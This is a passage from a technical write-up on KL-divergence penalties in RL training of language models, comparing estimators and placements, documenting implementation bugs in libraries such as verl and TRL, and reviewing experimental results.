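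Zhang and colleagues compared RPG with GRPO and with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. The table shows the best average accuracy over 32 answers per problem at any point in training:

| Best accuracy (%) | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0 | 40.6 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 57.4 | 47.4 | 94.3 |
| RPG, forward KL | 61.8 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
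| RPG, reverse KL | 52.6 | 49.4 | 95.4 |
| RPG with fixed coefficient, forward KL | 59.6 | 50.3 | 94.7 |
| RPG with fixed coefficient, reverse KL | 57.8 | 52.1 | 94.7 |

Zhang and colleagues list a final AIME25 score of 52.6% for RPG with reverse KL. This score is doubtful because it is higher than the best score they list, and a final score can't exceed the best.

All four RPG versions beat GRPO, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the importance weight. The RPG runs also used DAPO's selection of training problems and its penalty for overlong answers, allowed w to rise to 1.28 compared with 1.2 for GRPO, and reset the reference. DAPO beat GRPO by 13 points on AIME24 without any KL penalty, so changes of this kind can account for much of the gap. RPG beat DAPO by at most about 5 points on either AIME set, and RPG with reverse KL did worse than DAPO on AIME24. Forward KL did better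 on AIME24 and reverse KL on AIME25, so the results don't favor either direction.

### Clipping the penalty separately

Liu and colleagues propose correcting the KL loss with both the weight and PPO's clipping. They take the penalty's coefficient on the score function, such as δ for k2 as loss, and put it through the clipped objective. As a loss to minimize, with fixed(·) again marking a number that passes no gradient, the penalty is

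β · max( w · fixed(δ), clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · fixed(δ) ).

This gives the same gradient as w·k3 until the updates have moved a token's probability far enough in the direction the penalty favors, at which point clipping removes that token's gradient. Using 1 − r in place of δ would correct GRPO's forward-KL penalty in the same way. The derivation treats the whole response as one action, so a token-by-token implementation has to use each token's own ratio instead.

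A token's update can differ considerably depending on whether the penalty is part of the advantage or a separate loss term. Suppose the token's probability has risen from 0.25 at sampling to 0.35, so w = 1.4, with ε = 0.2, a reward advantage of +1, δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If the penalty is part of the advantage, the total is still positive and clipping removes the whole gradient, including the penalty's. In GRPO, clipping removes only the reward part, and the unweighted k3 penalty pushes the token's probability down with a coefficient of 0.039. Liu and colleagues' correction raises this coefficient to 0.070. A separate penalty therefore keeps acting on tokens whose probability has already risen too far, which is arguably when it is most useful.

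Their own training runs made a single update on each fresh batch, so they don't test the correction.

### Token weights and whole-response weights

The weight w_t corrects for sampling token t from π_old, but not for sampling the prefix before it from π_old. Suppose the first token of a response is A or B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. The current policy's distribution over the second token matches the reference's after A, but has a KL of 1 nat from it after B. The old policy chose B 50% of the time, and the current policy chooses it 20% of the time. The true sequence-level KL is 0.193 from the first token plus 0.20 × 1 from the second, or 0.393. With token-level weights the estimate is 0.193 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.693, because half the responses in the batch still begin with B.

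An exact correction has to multiply the weights of all the earlier tokens too. For B that product is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which reduces the second term to the right value. In long responses, however, the product becomes extremely uneven. Suppose the policy has moved only 0.001 nats per token since sampling, and the changes at different positions are independent. The average squared weight of a token is then about 1.002, and the average for a response is that number raised to the power of its length:

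| Tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared weight of a response | 1.2 | 7.4 | about 3,000 |
| Typical (median) weight | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Effective share of the batch | 82% | 14% | 0.03% |

The last row is 1 divided by the average squared weight, a common measure of how many equally weighted samples each sample in a weighted batch is worth on average. At 4,000 tokens, a batch of 512 responses is worth less than one equally weighted response. A few responses with very large weights would determine the update, and most batches would contain none of them.

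Shah and colleagues conclude that the exact sequence-level correction is too noisy for long responses. Programs that put the penalty in the reward use token-level weights instead, and GRPO-style programs use none. All the usual combinations of estimator and placement are therefore biased on stale samples, including k1 in the reward, which is correct on fresh ones. The size of the bias depends on how much the updates have changed the probabilities of the early tokens that set the direction of a response. Token-level weights are a reasonable compromise when π stays close to π_old, and clipping helps keep it there.

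### Squaring the log-ratio

Tang and Munos point to the average squared log-ratio, taken over samples from any other policy, as a penalty that doesn't need whole-response weights. They write that it is the only regularizer that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but they cite earlier work for this and give no proof.

Treat a response as a single choice and write D for its total log-ratio. Differentiating D²/2 gives the coefficient D, so a response pushes its own log-probability up or down in proportion to

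R − β·D − b

where b is a baseline. The optimal policy is π_ref·exp(R/β)/Z, so at the optimum R − β·D equals β·log Z for every response. If b is the batch average of R − β·D, the coefficient is zero for each response individually. It makes no difference which policy wrote them or how often each one appears.

A different penalty would have some other function of D as its coefficient. The total is constant at the optimum for all rewards only if that function is linear, which is true only of the square (apart from an added multiple of D, which the baseline cancels). The coefficient of k3 is 1 − r, and the total R − β·(1 − r) is constant at the forward-KL optimum instead, so k3 with this kind of baseline would lead to that policy.

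For GRPO's loss to have this guarantee after k2 replaces k3, the reward and the penalty must also have the same weights, and the baseline must cover both. Suppose token 2 of the running example earns reward 1, β = 1, and the tokens were sampled from the reference. At the optimum, (0.296, 0.644, 0.059), applying w to the reward but not to k2 leaves a gradient that would change the logits in proportion to (0.034, −0.041, 0.007). Training would therefore settle at a policy that gives the rewarded token less than its optimal probability.

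The guarantee also covers only the optimum. Until the policy reaches it, the updates depend on which responses are in the batch. If the network can't represent the optimum exactly, the policy it settles on depends on those responses too. The advantage is that the noise in D grows roughly with the square root of the response length, while whole-response weights get worse exponentially.

### Asynchronous training runs

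To test the estimators on stale samples, Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They set the asynchrony level, the maximum number of updates the sampling copy can lag behind, to 5, 10 or 20. The runs used Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, each up to 4,096 tokens long, β = 0.005 and up to 350 updates. In a separate experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH at asynchrony level 10.

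| Setting | Stability in the asynchronous runs |
|---|---|
| No KL penalty | unstable |
| k1 in reward | stable |
| k3 as loss | stable |
| k1 as loss | unstable |
| k3 in reward | unstable |

The pattern was the same for both models. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so β doesn't cancel when the penalty is in the reward. That may be why k1 in the reward worked here but caused a collapse in Yao and colleagues' GRPO runs. Shah and colleagues also evaluated the two stable Qwen2.5 models on other tasks, and the one trained with k1 in the reward scored higher on all of them.

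The most useful result is that training failed without a penalty, because it shows that the KL penalty is useful even when a program checks the answers and there is no flawed reward model to exploit. Shah and colleagues don't explain how the penalty stabilizes training. It plausibly keeps both the current policy and the one that generated the samples near the same fixed reference, and therefore near each other, so the importance weights stay moderate. The two estimators that failed don't have this effect. k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference on neglected tokens, and k1 as a loss pushes it away from the sampling policy, as shown above.

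The GRPO-style loss stayed stable without the importance weight at these levels of staleness, at least with a coefficient as small as 0.005. Shah and colleagues didn't run a version with the weight, so they didn't measure the effect of omitting it.

A fixed reference also penalizes the policy for useful changes. Shah and colleagues, crediting Bartoldson and colleagues, note that regularly resetting the reference to a recent policy can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. Each reset removes the accumulated penalty, so the KL term limits only recent drift, as in RPG. Because the penalty then no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, resets suit tasks with a reliable reward better than tasks where the penalty has to guard against errors in a learned reward.

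## Documented bugs and library settings

A mistake in the KL penalty rarely stops a training run. The model keeps generating text and the training curves keep changing, so people tend to find the mistake late or by reading the code. The best-known case comes from the first experiments that used the penalty on language models.

### The flipped sign

Ziegler and colleagues were training a GPT-2 model to continue book excerpts in a positive tone when a code refactor flipped the sign of the reward. Training then favored the continuations that human labelers rated worst. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was cheerful, so the model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

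A flipped reward usually produces gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this text stayed natural because the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. That sounds backward, since a flipped penalty should reward drift. It makes sense if the refactor reversed the whole penalized reward, penalty included, and reversed the penalty a second time inside it. With D for the total log-ratio of a response:

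- intended: R − β·D
- whole reward reversed: −(R − β·D) = −R + β·D
- penalty reversed as well: −(R + β·D) = −R − β·D

The last line has a reversed reward and a correct penalty. In the running example, suppose token 2 earns reward 1, the others earn 0, and β = 1:

| What training maximizes | Best policy |
|---|---|
| R − D (intended) | (0.30, 0.64, 0.06) |
| R + D (penalty reversed) | (0, 0, 1) |
| −R + D (whole reward reversed) | (0, 0, 1) |
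| −R − D (both reversals) | (0.67, 0.20, 0.13) |

In the two middle rows, the objective rewards drift from the reference, and the policy collapses onto the token to which the reference gives the lowest probability. In text, this produces gibberish. With both reversals, the best policy is the reference tilted toward low scores, so it favors low-scoring text that the reference could plausibly have written.

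The KL curve would not have revealed the bug, because the reference KL of the best policy is 0.12 in the first row and 0.09 in the last. The raw reward is a better warning sign, because it falls throughout such a run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler halt training, an idea modeled on the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

### Estimates differentiated as losses

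Tang and Munos name two open-source projects whose KL losses may have the wrong gradient: TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and Open Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI. They find the same design in the pseudocode of the DeepSeek papers that introduced and popularized GRPO, and in later work that borrowed from those papers.

With k1 as the loss, raising β doesn't lower the reference KL, because the penalty's gradient averages to zero. With k3, raising β does lower it, so the code appears to work even though it follows the gradient of the forward KL. A loss whose gradient is δ·∇log π, such as k2 or fixed(δ)·log π, fixes both problems. If applied per token, it still ignores each token's effect on the KL at later tokens.

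Tang and Munos also list the 2019 code of Ziegler and colleagues among the releases that differentiate an estimate of the KL. However, the formula in the accompanying paper subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient on fresh samples.

A report of a run should give the exact code version as well as the project's name, because two runs from the same project a few weeks apart may have used different code. In January 2025, for example, the developer vwxyzjn (2025) opened a thread called *GRPO implementation update* to share progress on Open Instruct's GRPO code. The developer thanked a contributor for a fix and posted charts from a run without it.

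### The inverted ratio

k3 is r − 1 − log r, with r = π_ref/π. Writing the ratio the other way up is an easy mistake, and the result looks plausible. Let u = π/π_ref. Then u − 1 − log u is also never negative and is also zero when the models agree. But its average over the policy's samples is different. The first term averages to

E[u] = Σ_a π(a)² / π_ref(a) = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)

where χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a (π(a) − π_ref(a))² / π_ref(a). This chi-square divergence divides by the reference's probabilities, unlike the one that governs the variance of k3. The logarithm averages to the KL, since log u = δ. Therefore

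E[u − 1 − log u] = χ²(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref).

In the running example, the inverted formula gives 0.191 − 0.119 = 0.072, which is 40% too low. When the policy and the reference are close, the chi-square divergence is about twice the KL, so subtracting the KL from it gives about the right value. For the close pair, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) against (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), the inverted formula gives 0.00508 instead of 0.00503. A test early in training would not catch the error, because the policy is still close to the reference.

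The inverted formula is correct for tokens sampled from the reference, because u then averages to 1 and −log u averages to the forward KL. The mistake is using it on tokens sampled from the policy. TorchRL's documentation calls its k3 function "direction-neutral" because the order of the two arguments determines which KL it estimates. If a program samples tokens from the policy but swaps the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities in the call, the function computes the inverted formula.

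Even a careful paper can contain the slip. Tang and Munos print k3 correctly, but the sentence below the formula gives its control variate as 1 − π/π_ref and describes it as having an average of zero. Its true average is −χ²(π‖π_ref). Adding it to δ, as the sentence suggests, gives 1 − u + log u, the inverted formula with a minus sign:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
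| k3 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 6.697 | 0.119 |
| Inverted ratio | 0.064 | 0.047 | 1.403 | 0.072 |
| δ plus the misprinted control variate | −0.064 | −0.047 | −1.403 | −0.072 |

The inverted ratio does less harm in a loss than in a logged metric, at least for small drifts. Its coefficient on the score function is u − 1, and its average gradient is that of half the chi-square divergence. In the running example this gradient is (0.146, −0.135, −0.011), close to the correct (0.152, −0.128, −0.024). But the coefficient can become very large for tokens the policy has come to overuse. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the policy gives it 0.5, the coefficient is 4,999, compared with 8.5 for k2 and 1 for k3. The symptom would be a sudden jump in the gradient once the policy has learned a habit that the reference lacks.

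### Negative KL readings

A negative KL in a log can occur without a bug, because k1 is negative for many single tokens and its average over a small batch can be negative by chance. For the close pair, the average of k1 over 100 tokens is negative about 31% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, its standard error is 0.001, a fifth of the KL, so a negative average almost certainly indicates a bug.

Three bugs can cause it: using stale tokens without an importance weight, masking out the end-of-text token, and swapping the two models in the log-ratio, which reverses the sign of every value.

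k3 can't be negative in exact arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, rounding can produce values around −0.0000001 when the two models nearly agree, because the program subtracts numbers that are almost equal. Anything clearly below zero points to a wrong formula, such as the misprinted control variate.

### Log-probabilities from the wrong source

The TRL pull request *Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch* (LeonEricsson, 2025) deals with a mismatch in token probabilities between vLLM, which generates the responses, and the code that trains on them. Its original title described off-policy training caused by numerical differences in vLLM. The pull request adds an importance weight for each token, equal to the training code's probability for that token divided by vLLM's, with an upper limit.

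vLLM sometimes returned NaN ("not a number") as the log-probability of the token it had just chosen. A single NaN makes the average over the whole batch NaN, even if a mask multiplies it by zero, so the code has to replace it before doing any arithmetic.

The other fault was that earlier versions of vLLM could not return log-probabilities from the final distribution, which the sampler used after processing the model's output. Temperature is one setting that can make this distribution differ from the model's original one. Suppose the running example's policy samples at temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to (0.853, 0.146, 0.0002). If the code scores the tokens with the original policy, k1 averages 0.240. This matches neither the original policy's KL of 0.119 nor the sharpened policy's KL of 0.308.

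Lambert's code sketch for logging the KL runs both models over the generated tokens, looks up each token's log-probability and subtracts the sums. It leaves out the mask for the prompt and a one-position shift in the lookup, which a real program needs because a language model's output at one position is the distribution for the next token. A program without the shift still reports a KL of exactly zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so the common check for zero KL at that point doesn't find the error.

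### Faults in verl's KL code

The training library verl offers a way to combine a good KL value with the correct gradient. Adding a plus sign to an estimator's name, as in `k3+`, makes the loss

k2 − fixed(k2) + fixed(k3).

The first two terms cancel in value, so the log shows k3. Only the first has a gradient, so the update follows k2.

When verl's developers introduced the option, every run that selected it crashed at the first training step that computed the KL, because the outer function passed the whole name, including the plus sign, to an inner function that recognized only the plain names. A fix merged in April 2026 removes the plus sign before the lookup and adds two regression tests. According to its description, the feature had never worked from end to end, although the documentation had advertised it. Any result attributed to `k3+` in unmodified verl from before that date must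 come from different code.

In the ordinary k3 loss, verl caps each token's k3 at 10 for numerical stability. A capped value has zero gradient, so a token contributes nothing to the penalty's gradient once its k3 exceeds 10. This happens when the policy's probability for the token falls below about 7% of the reference's. At a tenth of the reference's probability, the coefficient on the gradient of the token's log-probability is −9. At a twentieth, it is zero, but would be −19 without the cap.

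The limit prevents the bursts that make k3 unstable, but it also removes most of the gradient that would restore tokens whose probability has fallen sharply. If the probability of token 3 falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the average gradient for its logit is −0.099 with plain k3, −0.005 with k2 and −0.0001 with verl's limited k3. Training with this loss therefore gives up the forward KL's main advantage. `k3+` avoids the problem because the limit affects only the logged value.

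Limiting k3 in the reward slows the runaway. When token 3 has a probability of 0.001, the penalty gradient on its logit is 0.010 instead of 0.094, but it still has the wrong sign.

verl's combinations of settings can also disable or distort the penalty without an error message:

- The penalty in the reward goes through verl's GRPO function, which adds up a response's token rewards and normalizes the total within the group. β then cancels whenever all the responses have the same score. Setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false prevents this.
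- GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each component of the reward separately, reads the component scores directly. It uses the token-level rewards only when there are no such scores, so a penalty subtracted from those rewards never reaches the update.
- The documentation lists `full`, the exact sum over the vocabulary, as a supported estimator. The function that should compute it raises an error.

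### A test on three tokens

verl's regression tests suggest a cheap check for any implementation. Set the reward to zero and β to 1, and give the code each of the three tokens of the running example, with its probability as a fixed weight. This replaces sampling with an exact average, so the gradient for the three logits has no noise and identifies the fault:

| Penalty | Gradient for the three logits |
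|---|---|
| Correct: k1 in reward or k2 as loss | (0.152, −0.128, −0.024) |
| Correct estimator, sign flipped | (−0.152, 0.128, 0.024) |
| k1 as loss | (0, 0, 0) |
| k3 as loss | (0.200, −0.110, −0.090) |
| k3 in reward | (−0.048, −0.018, 0.066) |
| Inverted k3 as loss | (0.146, −0.135, −0.011) |
| Inverted k3 in reward | (−0.006, −0.007, 0.013) |
| Absolute log-ratio as loss | (0.420, −0.406, −0.014) |
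| Absolute log-ratio in reward | (−0.011, −0.009, 0.020) |

The last two rows cover verl's `abs` option. As a loss, the absolute log-ratio has a coefficient of 1 for overused tokens and −1 for underused ones. Its average gradient therefore equals that of Σ_a |π(a) − π_ref(a)|, which pulls the policy back about as hard for small drifts as for large ones. In the reward, the option discards the sign of the log-ratio, as k2 and k3 do there, so the policy moves away from the reference.

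The test covers one position and fresh tokens, so it doesn't detect a missing importance weight, a wrong mask or a loss that ignores later tokens.

### Current settings

verl's *Config Explanation*, in the version of October 2026, switches both placements off by default. A user who selects GRPO has to set `use_kl_loss` to true as well. The coefficient of 0.001 appears in the configuration either way, so its presence there doesn't mean that a run had a penalty. verl's page on GRPO recommends switching the KL loss off for Dr. GRPO, but nothing in the method requires it, and Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs combined the two.

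Shah and colleagues list the arguments that select k1 in the reward for verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. They also note that Prime-RL, which they used for those asynchronous runs, seems to have removed its KL loss. Anyone repeating the runs on a version without that loss would need to add the penalty back.

| Library | Placement | Estimator and settings |
|---|---|---|
| verl | Off by default; either placement available | Loss: k3 with β = 0.001; `k3+` gives the reverse-KL gradient. Reward: k1, with `use_kl_in_reward=True` and `kl_penalty="kl"` |
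| OpenRLHF | Reward, if `use_kl_loss` stays unset | k1, with `kl_estimator="k1"` |
| SkyRL | Reward, with `use_kl_in_reward=True` | k1, with `kl_estimator_type="k1"` |
| TRL (GRPO) | Loss | `beta` sets the coefficient |
| TorchRL (GRPO) | Loss | k3 |
| Open Instruct, as of 2025 | Loss, token by token | A differentiated KL estimate |
| Prime-RL | None | KL loss apparently removed |

Liu and colleagues, whose analysis recommends k2 as the loss, also published the code for that analysis as a pull request to OpenRLHF. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the reverse KL as the intended penalty for GRPO, but the gradient depends on the estimator used. The documentation's recipe for GSPO, a variant that computes importance weights for whole responses, sets `beta` to zero because the original GSPO work did so.

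verl's default KL coefficient in the loss, 0.001, is a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Together with the limit on k3, it makes the penalty very weak. The penalty's coefficient on a token's score function can't exceed about 0.013 in size, while group-normalized advantages are usually around 1. Anyone who copies the default should check that the reference KL responds to it.

verl's default for the reward is ambiguous. The sample configuration sets the coefficient to 0.005, while the explanation below it gives 0.001. At a drift of 0.01 nats per token, a 4,000-token response would lose 0.20 of its reward in one case and 0.04 in the other. Setting the value explicitly avoids the question.

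verl can also adjust this coefficient toward a target KL, using the rule of Ziegler and colleagues. The configuration's target is 0.1, and the right value depends on whether the code measures the KL per token or per response. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on 24-token continuations in their sentiment runs, or about 0.4 per token.

The KL penalty in the reward and the KL term in the loss have separate switches. One part of the documentation implies that the loss term replaces the reward penalty, while another allows both at once. With k1 in the reward and `k3+` in the loss, each term contributes a full reverse-KL gradient at the token's own position, so the penalty is counted twice there.

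The default batch settings also produce stale samples, because verl's example makes four updates on each batch of 1,024. The KL function can't apply the missing importance weight because it receives only the current and reference log-probabilities. Raising the mini-batch size to the full batch removes this source of staleness but reduces the number of updates per batch from four to one.

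## Training runs that compare the choices

The gradient of each combination of estimator and placement can be derived with algebra, but measuring how much the differences affect the finished model requires training runs. Shah and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Tang and Munos all compared combinations on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. None used rewards from a learned model, the kind the penalty was designed for.

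### A model small enough to solve exactly

In Shah and colleagues' toy model of zeros and ones, the probability that token t is a one is

p_t = σ( a + b · c_{t−1} ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where c_{t−1} counts the ones so far. The parameter a sets how often ones appear, and b sets how strongly earlier ones encourage later ones. The reference has the same form with its own two parameters. As in a language model, an early token changes the later probabilities.

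Two tokens are enough to see the four combinations differ. Suppose the policy has a = 0 and b = 1, and the reference has a = 0 and b = 0. Both start with a one half the time. After a one, the policy writes another with probability 0.73 and the reference with probability 0.50; after a zero, they agree. The sequence-level KL is 0.055, and the average gradients are:

| Penalty | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
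|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient, and k1 in reward | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| k3 as loss | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| k1 as loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in reward | 0.011 | −0.017 |

Gradient descent should lower b, the parameter in which the policy differs from the reference, but with k3 in the reward it raises b. Using k3 as a loss gives a gradient with the right signs, but its entry for b is 18% too large and its entry for a is 8% too small.

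The measured errors fit this pattern. k3 had high bias and high variance both as a reward and as a loss. k1 as a loss had lower variance, but its estimates were centered on zero, which is not the correct value.

### Four combinations on two language models

In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They sampled five responses per prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens, and made one update per batch, so every update used samples from the current model. The advantage of a response was its reward minus the average reward of the other four, with no division by a standard deviation. They tried β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

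| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in reward | stable, with the highest scores |
| k3 as loss | stable, with lower scores |
| k1 as loss | unstable in some runs with each model |
| k3 in reward | partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 as the loss, the Llama model became unstable at β = 0.05, 0.3 and 1 but not at 0.1. This loss adds noise that grows steadily with β, so the pattern of failures was probably due to chance. Where training stayed stable, the results resembled those of training without a penalty.

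The leave-one-out baseline may have made the noise more harmful. Using k1 as a loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every token's advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, these advantages never exceed 1, so at β = 1 no response has a positive advantage after the subtraction. Each update then lowers the probability of the responses in the batch, including most of the correct ones, and this effect cancels only when averaged over many samples.

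Shah and colleagues also argue that instability is more likely when the update direction is not the gradient of any objective. In their toy model, k3 as loss gives such a direction. In a true gradient, the entry for a changes with b at the same rate as the entry for b changes with a, but in the two-token case above, the rates for k3 as loss are 0.098 and 0.156. Yet k3 as loss trained stably, so this property alone can't explain the failures. The push away from the reference is a more direct explanation for the failure of k3 in the reward, as noise is for the failure of k1 as loss.

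### The gap between the two stable settings

After 250 training steps with Qwen, and in a matching comparison with Llama, k1 in the reward beat k3 as loss on every test. The in-domain tests were MATH500 and MATH², which are also mathematics problems. The out-of-domain tests were the college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains were:

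| | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% correct to 42.5% counts as about 6%. Qwen gained more out of domain, while Llama gained more in domain. The claim that the correct gradient helps a model generalize to other subjects therefore rests mainly on Qwen's results. The three MMLU subjects also have only 100 to 150 questions each.

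The scores average 32 answers per problem over three seeds. The paper describes these as seeds for the final evaluations, so they may not be separate training runs. In that case, the spread across seeds reflects how much a finished model's answers vary, but not how much the model would change if it were trained again.

The strength of the penalty could also explain part of the gap. Both settings did better as β fell, and 0.05 was the lowest value tried, so a setting that constrains the policy less at the same β would look better for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues also found that k3 as loss kept the sequence-level forward KL lower, while k1 in the reward left the policy with less entropy. Both findings are consistent with k1 in the reward letting the policy move further from the reference. But k3 as loss reduces a forward KL directly, so it should produce a low forward KL in any case.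 The researchers write that these measurements don't directly explain the gap.

A follow-up test makes the gradient a more likely cause of the gain. These Qwen runs used the same estimate, either k1 or k3, in both the reward and the loss, and lasted 150 steps at β = 0.1. Both versions beat k3 as loss and scored about as well as k1 in the reward. k1 in the reward was best in domain, and k3 in both places was best out of domain. Three implementations of the correct gradient therefore did similarly well, which would be unlikely if the gain came from something particular to putting the penalty in the reward.

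None of this shows that the penalty itself was useful. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on CodeIO, where the model reads a code snippet and predicts the output from the input, or the input from the output. The experiment used 15,000 generated problems, four responses per prompt and β = 0.1. The run without a penalty did best, while using k1 as a loss or k3 in the reward tended to hurt performance. In the MATH comparison, the charts of final scores use the model before training as the baseline, so they don't show how k1 in the reward compares with no penalty.

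### Why GRPO breaks the winning setting

k1 in the reward won these comparisons, yet it made all three of Yao and colleagues' GRPO runs collapse. The likely reason is group normalization, which cancels β when every response earns the same reward. The leave-one-out baseline keeps β in the advantages, as the earlier group of four correct responses shows:

| Log-ratio of the response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
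|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out baseline, β = 0.05 | +0.13 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.20 |
| GRPO, any β | +1.07 | +0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |

With the leave-one-out baseline, the penalty stays small relative to the reward. In a group of four responses with one correct, the correct response has an advantage of about 1. Halving β halves the numbers in the first row.

Liu and colleagues describe the same weakness when there is no KL penalty. If four rewards alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001, group normalization turns them into advantages of about −0.87 and +0.87. They propose a lower limit on the standard deviation, such as 0.1. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, this limit would shrink GRPO's advantages to a fifth at β = 0.01, but it would change little at β = 0.05, where the standard deviation is already 0.094. Their other recommendation, to normalize only the reward part and leave the KL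 coefficient unchanged, is more reliable.

Group normalization can also interact with a penalty in less harmful ways. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested twelve changes to a training recipe on very small models, with 70 runs for each. The changes included a KL penalty with β = 1, division by the group's standard deviation, and a combination of the two. The paper measured how many more successful groups a run needed than under the original recipe, and runs with the combination needed about as many as the original. If the penalty was outside the division, the two changes may have offset each other because rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward term and makes the penalty relatively weaker.

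### k2 and k3 as losses

Liu and colleagues compared only losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt, one update per batch and β = 0.5. The reward had one part for a correct answer and one for using the required format. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and on three general ones (ARC-c, GPQA and MMLU-Pro).

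| | 1.5B, math | 1.5B, general | 7B, math | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 as loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 as loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 as loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

k1 as loss behaved almost exactly like no penalty at 1.5 billion parameters, as the algebra predicts. At 7 billion, the run suddenly drifted further from the reference late in training, though its scores stayed close to those without a penalty. Neither run failed as some of those with the leave-one-out baseline did. Group-normalized advantages are larger, and β was 0.5, so the added noise counted for less than it did at β = 1.

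The two real penalties lowered scores by 7 to 12 points in mathematics and 20 to 30 points on the general benchmarks. Much of that drop probably has little to do with reasoning. On ARC-c, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.2% before training, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on mathematics without a penalty raised this to 81.7%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model that much science, so it most likely learned to give answers in a form that the grading program accepts. With k2 as loss and β = 0.5, the model reached only 31.3%, so the penalty seems to have kept it close to its original way of answering.

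A coefficient of 0.5 is 12.5 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of a very heavy penalty more clearly than the difference between k2 and k3. In the training curves, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and gave steadier rewards, but k3 at times earned higher rewards. With the 7-billion-parameter model, k3 also produced shorter and more variable responses.

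The cap on k3's coefficient can explain the extra drift. Suppose a token has a reference probability of 1% and choosing it raises the advantage by 1 on average. With β = 0.5, the token's probability settles at about 7% under k2 and 51% under k3. k3 has higher final scores on all four averages, but by no more than 1.8 points. Liu and colleagues prefer k2 for its stability, and the benchmark results don't strongly support or contradict that preference.

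None of the runs put k1 in the reward, so they don't test the paper's proof that doing so is equivalent to using k2 as a loss.

### Reward at equal KL

The same β doesn't constrain every method equally, so a run can reach a higher reward just because it is less constrained. Tang and Munos avoided this problem in their reward experiment by plotting training reward against the sequence-level KL from the reference. On this plot, a method is better if it reaches the same reward at a lower KL, whatever its β.

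Raising β made training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model more efficient, with the policy reaching the same reward at a lower KL. Using k1 as loss was the least efficient at any β, as expected, because it applies no penalty. The results for k3 as loss and the token-level loss with coefficient δ remained close at several values of β.

That match agrees with the small gap between k2 and k3 in the benchmark scores above, though those runs had a much heavier penalty. The match doesn't contradict the advantage of k1 in the reward, because both of these losses leave out a token's effect on later tokens. Tang and Munos expect the direction of the KL to matter more in long runs that move the policy far from its reference, but did not test this.

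### Training without a penalty

In each comparison with a program-checked reward and fresh samples, the run without a penalty did as well as the regularized runs or better. Many large training recipes also omit the penalty. DAPO, for example, removed the KL term from GRPO-style training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that DAPO did this because a large divergence from the initial model need not be a problem if it supports better reasoning. The paper also cites Hu and colleagues (2025), who improved reasoning with ordinary PPO and no KL penalty. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and time, because training no longer requires loading a reference model and running it over every response.

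Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* follows the move away from the KL penalty into 2026. GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Training without the penalty can work partly because reinforcement learning on a model's own samples already tends to keep the model near its starting point. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning favors those close to the original model. In their experiments, the KL divergence between the trained and original models predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model lost.

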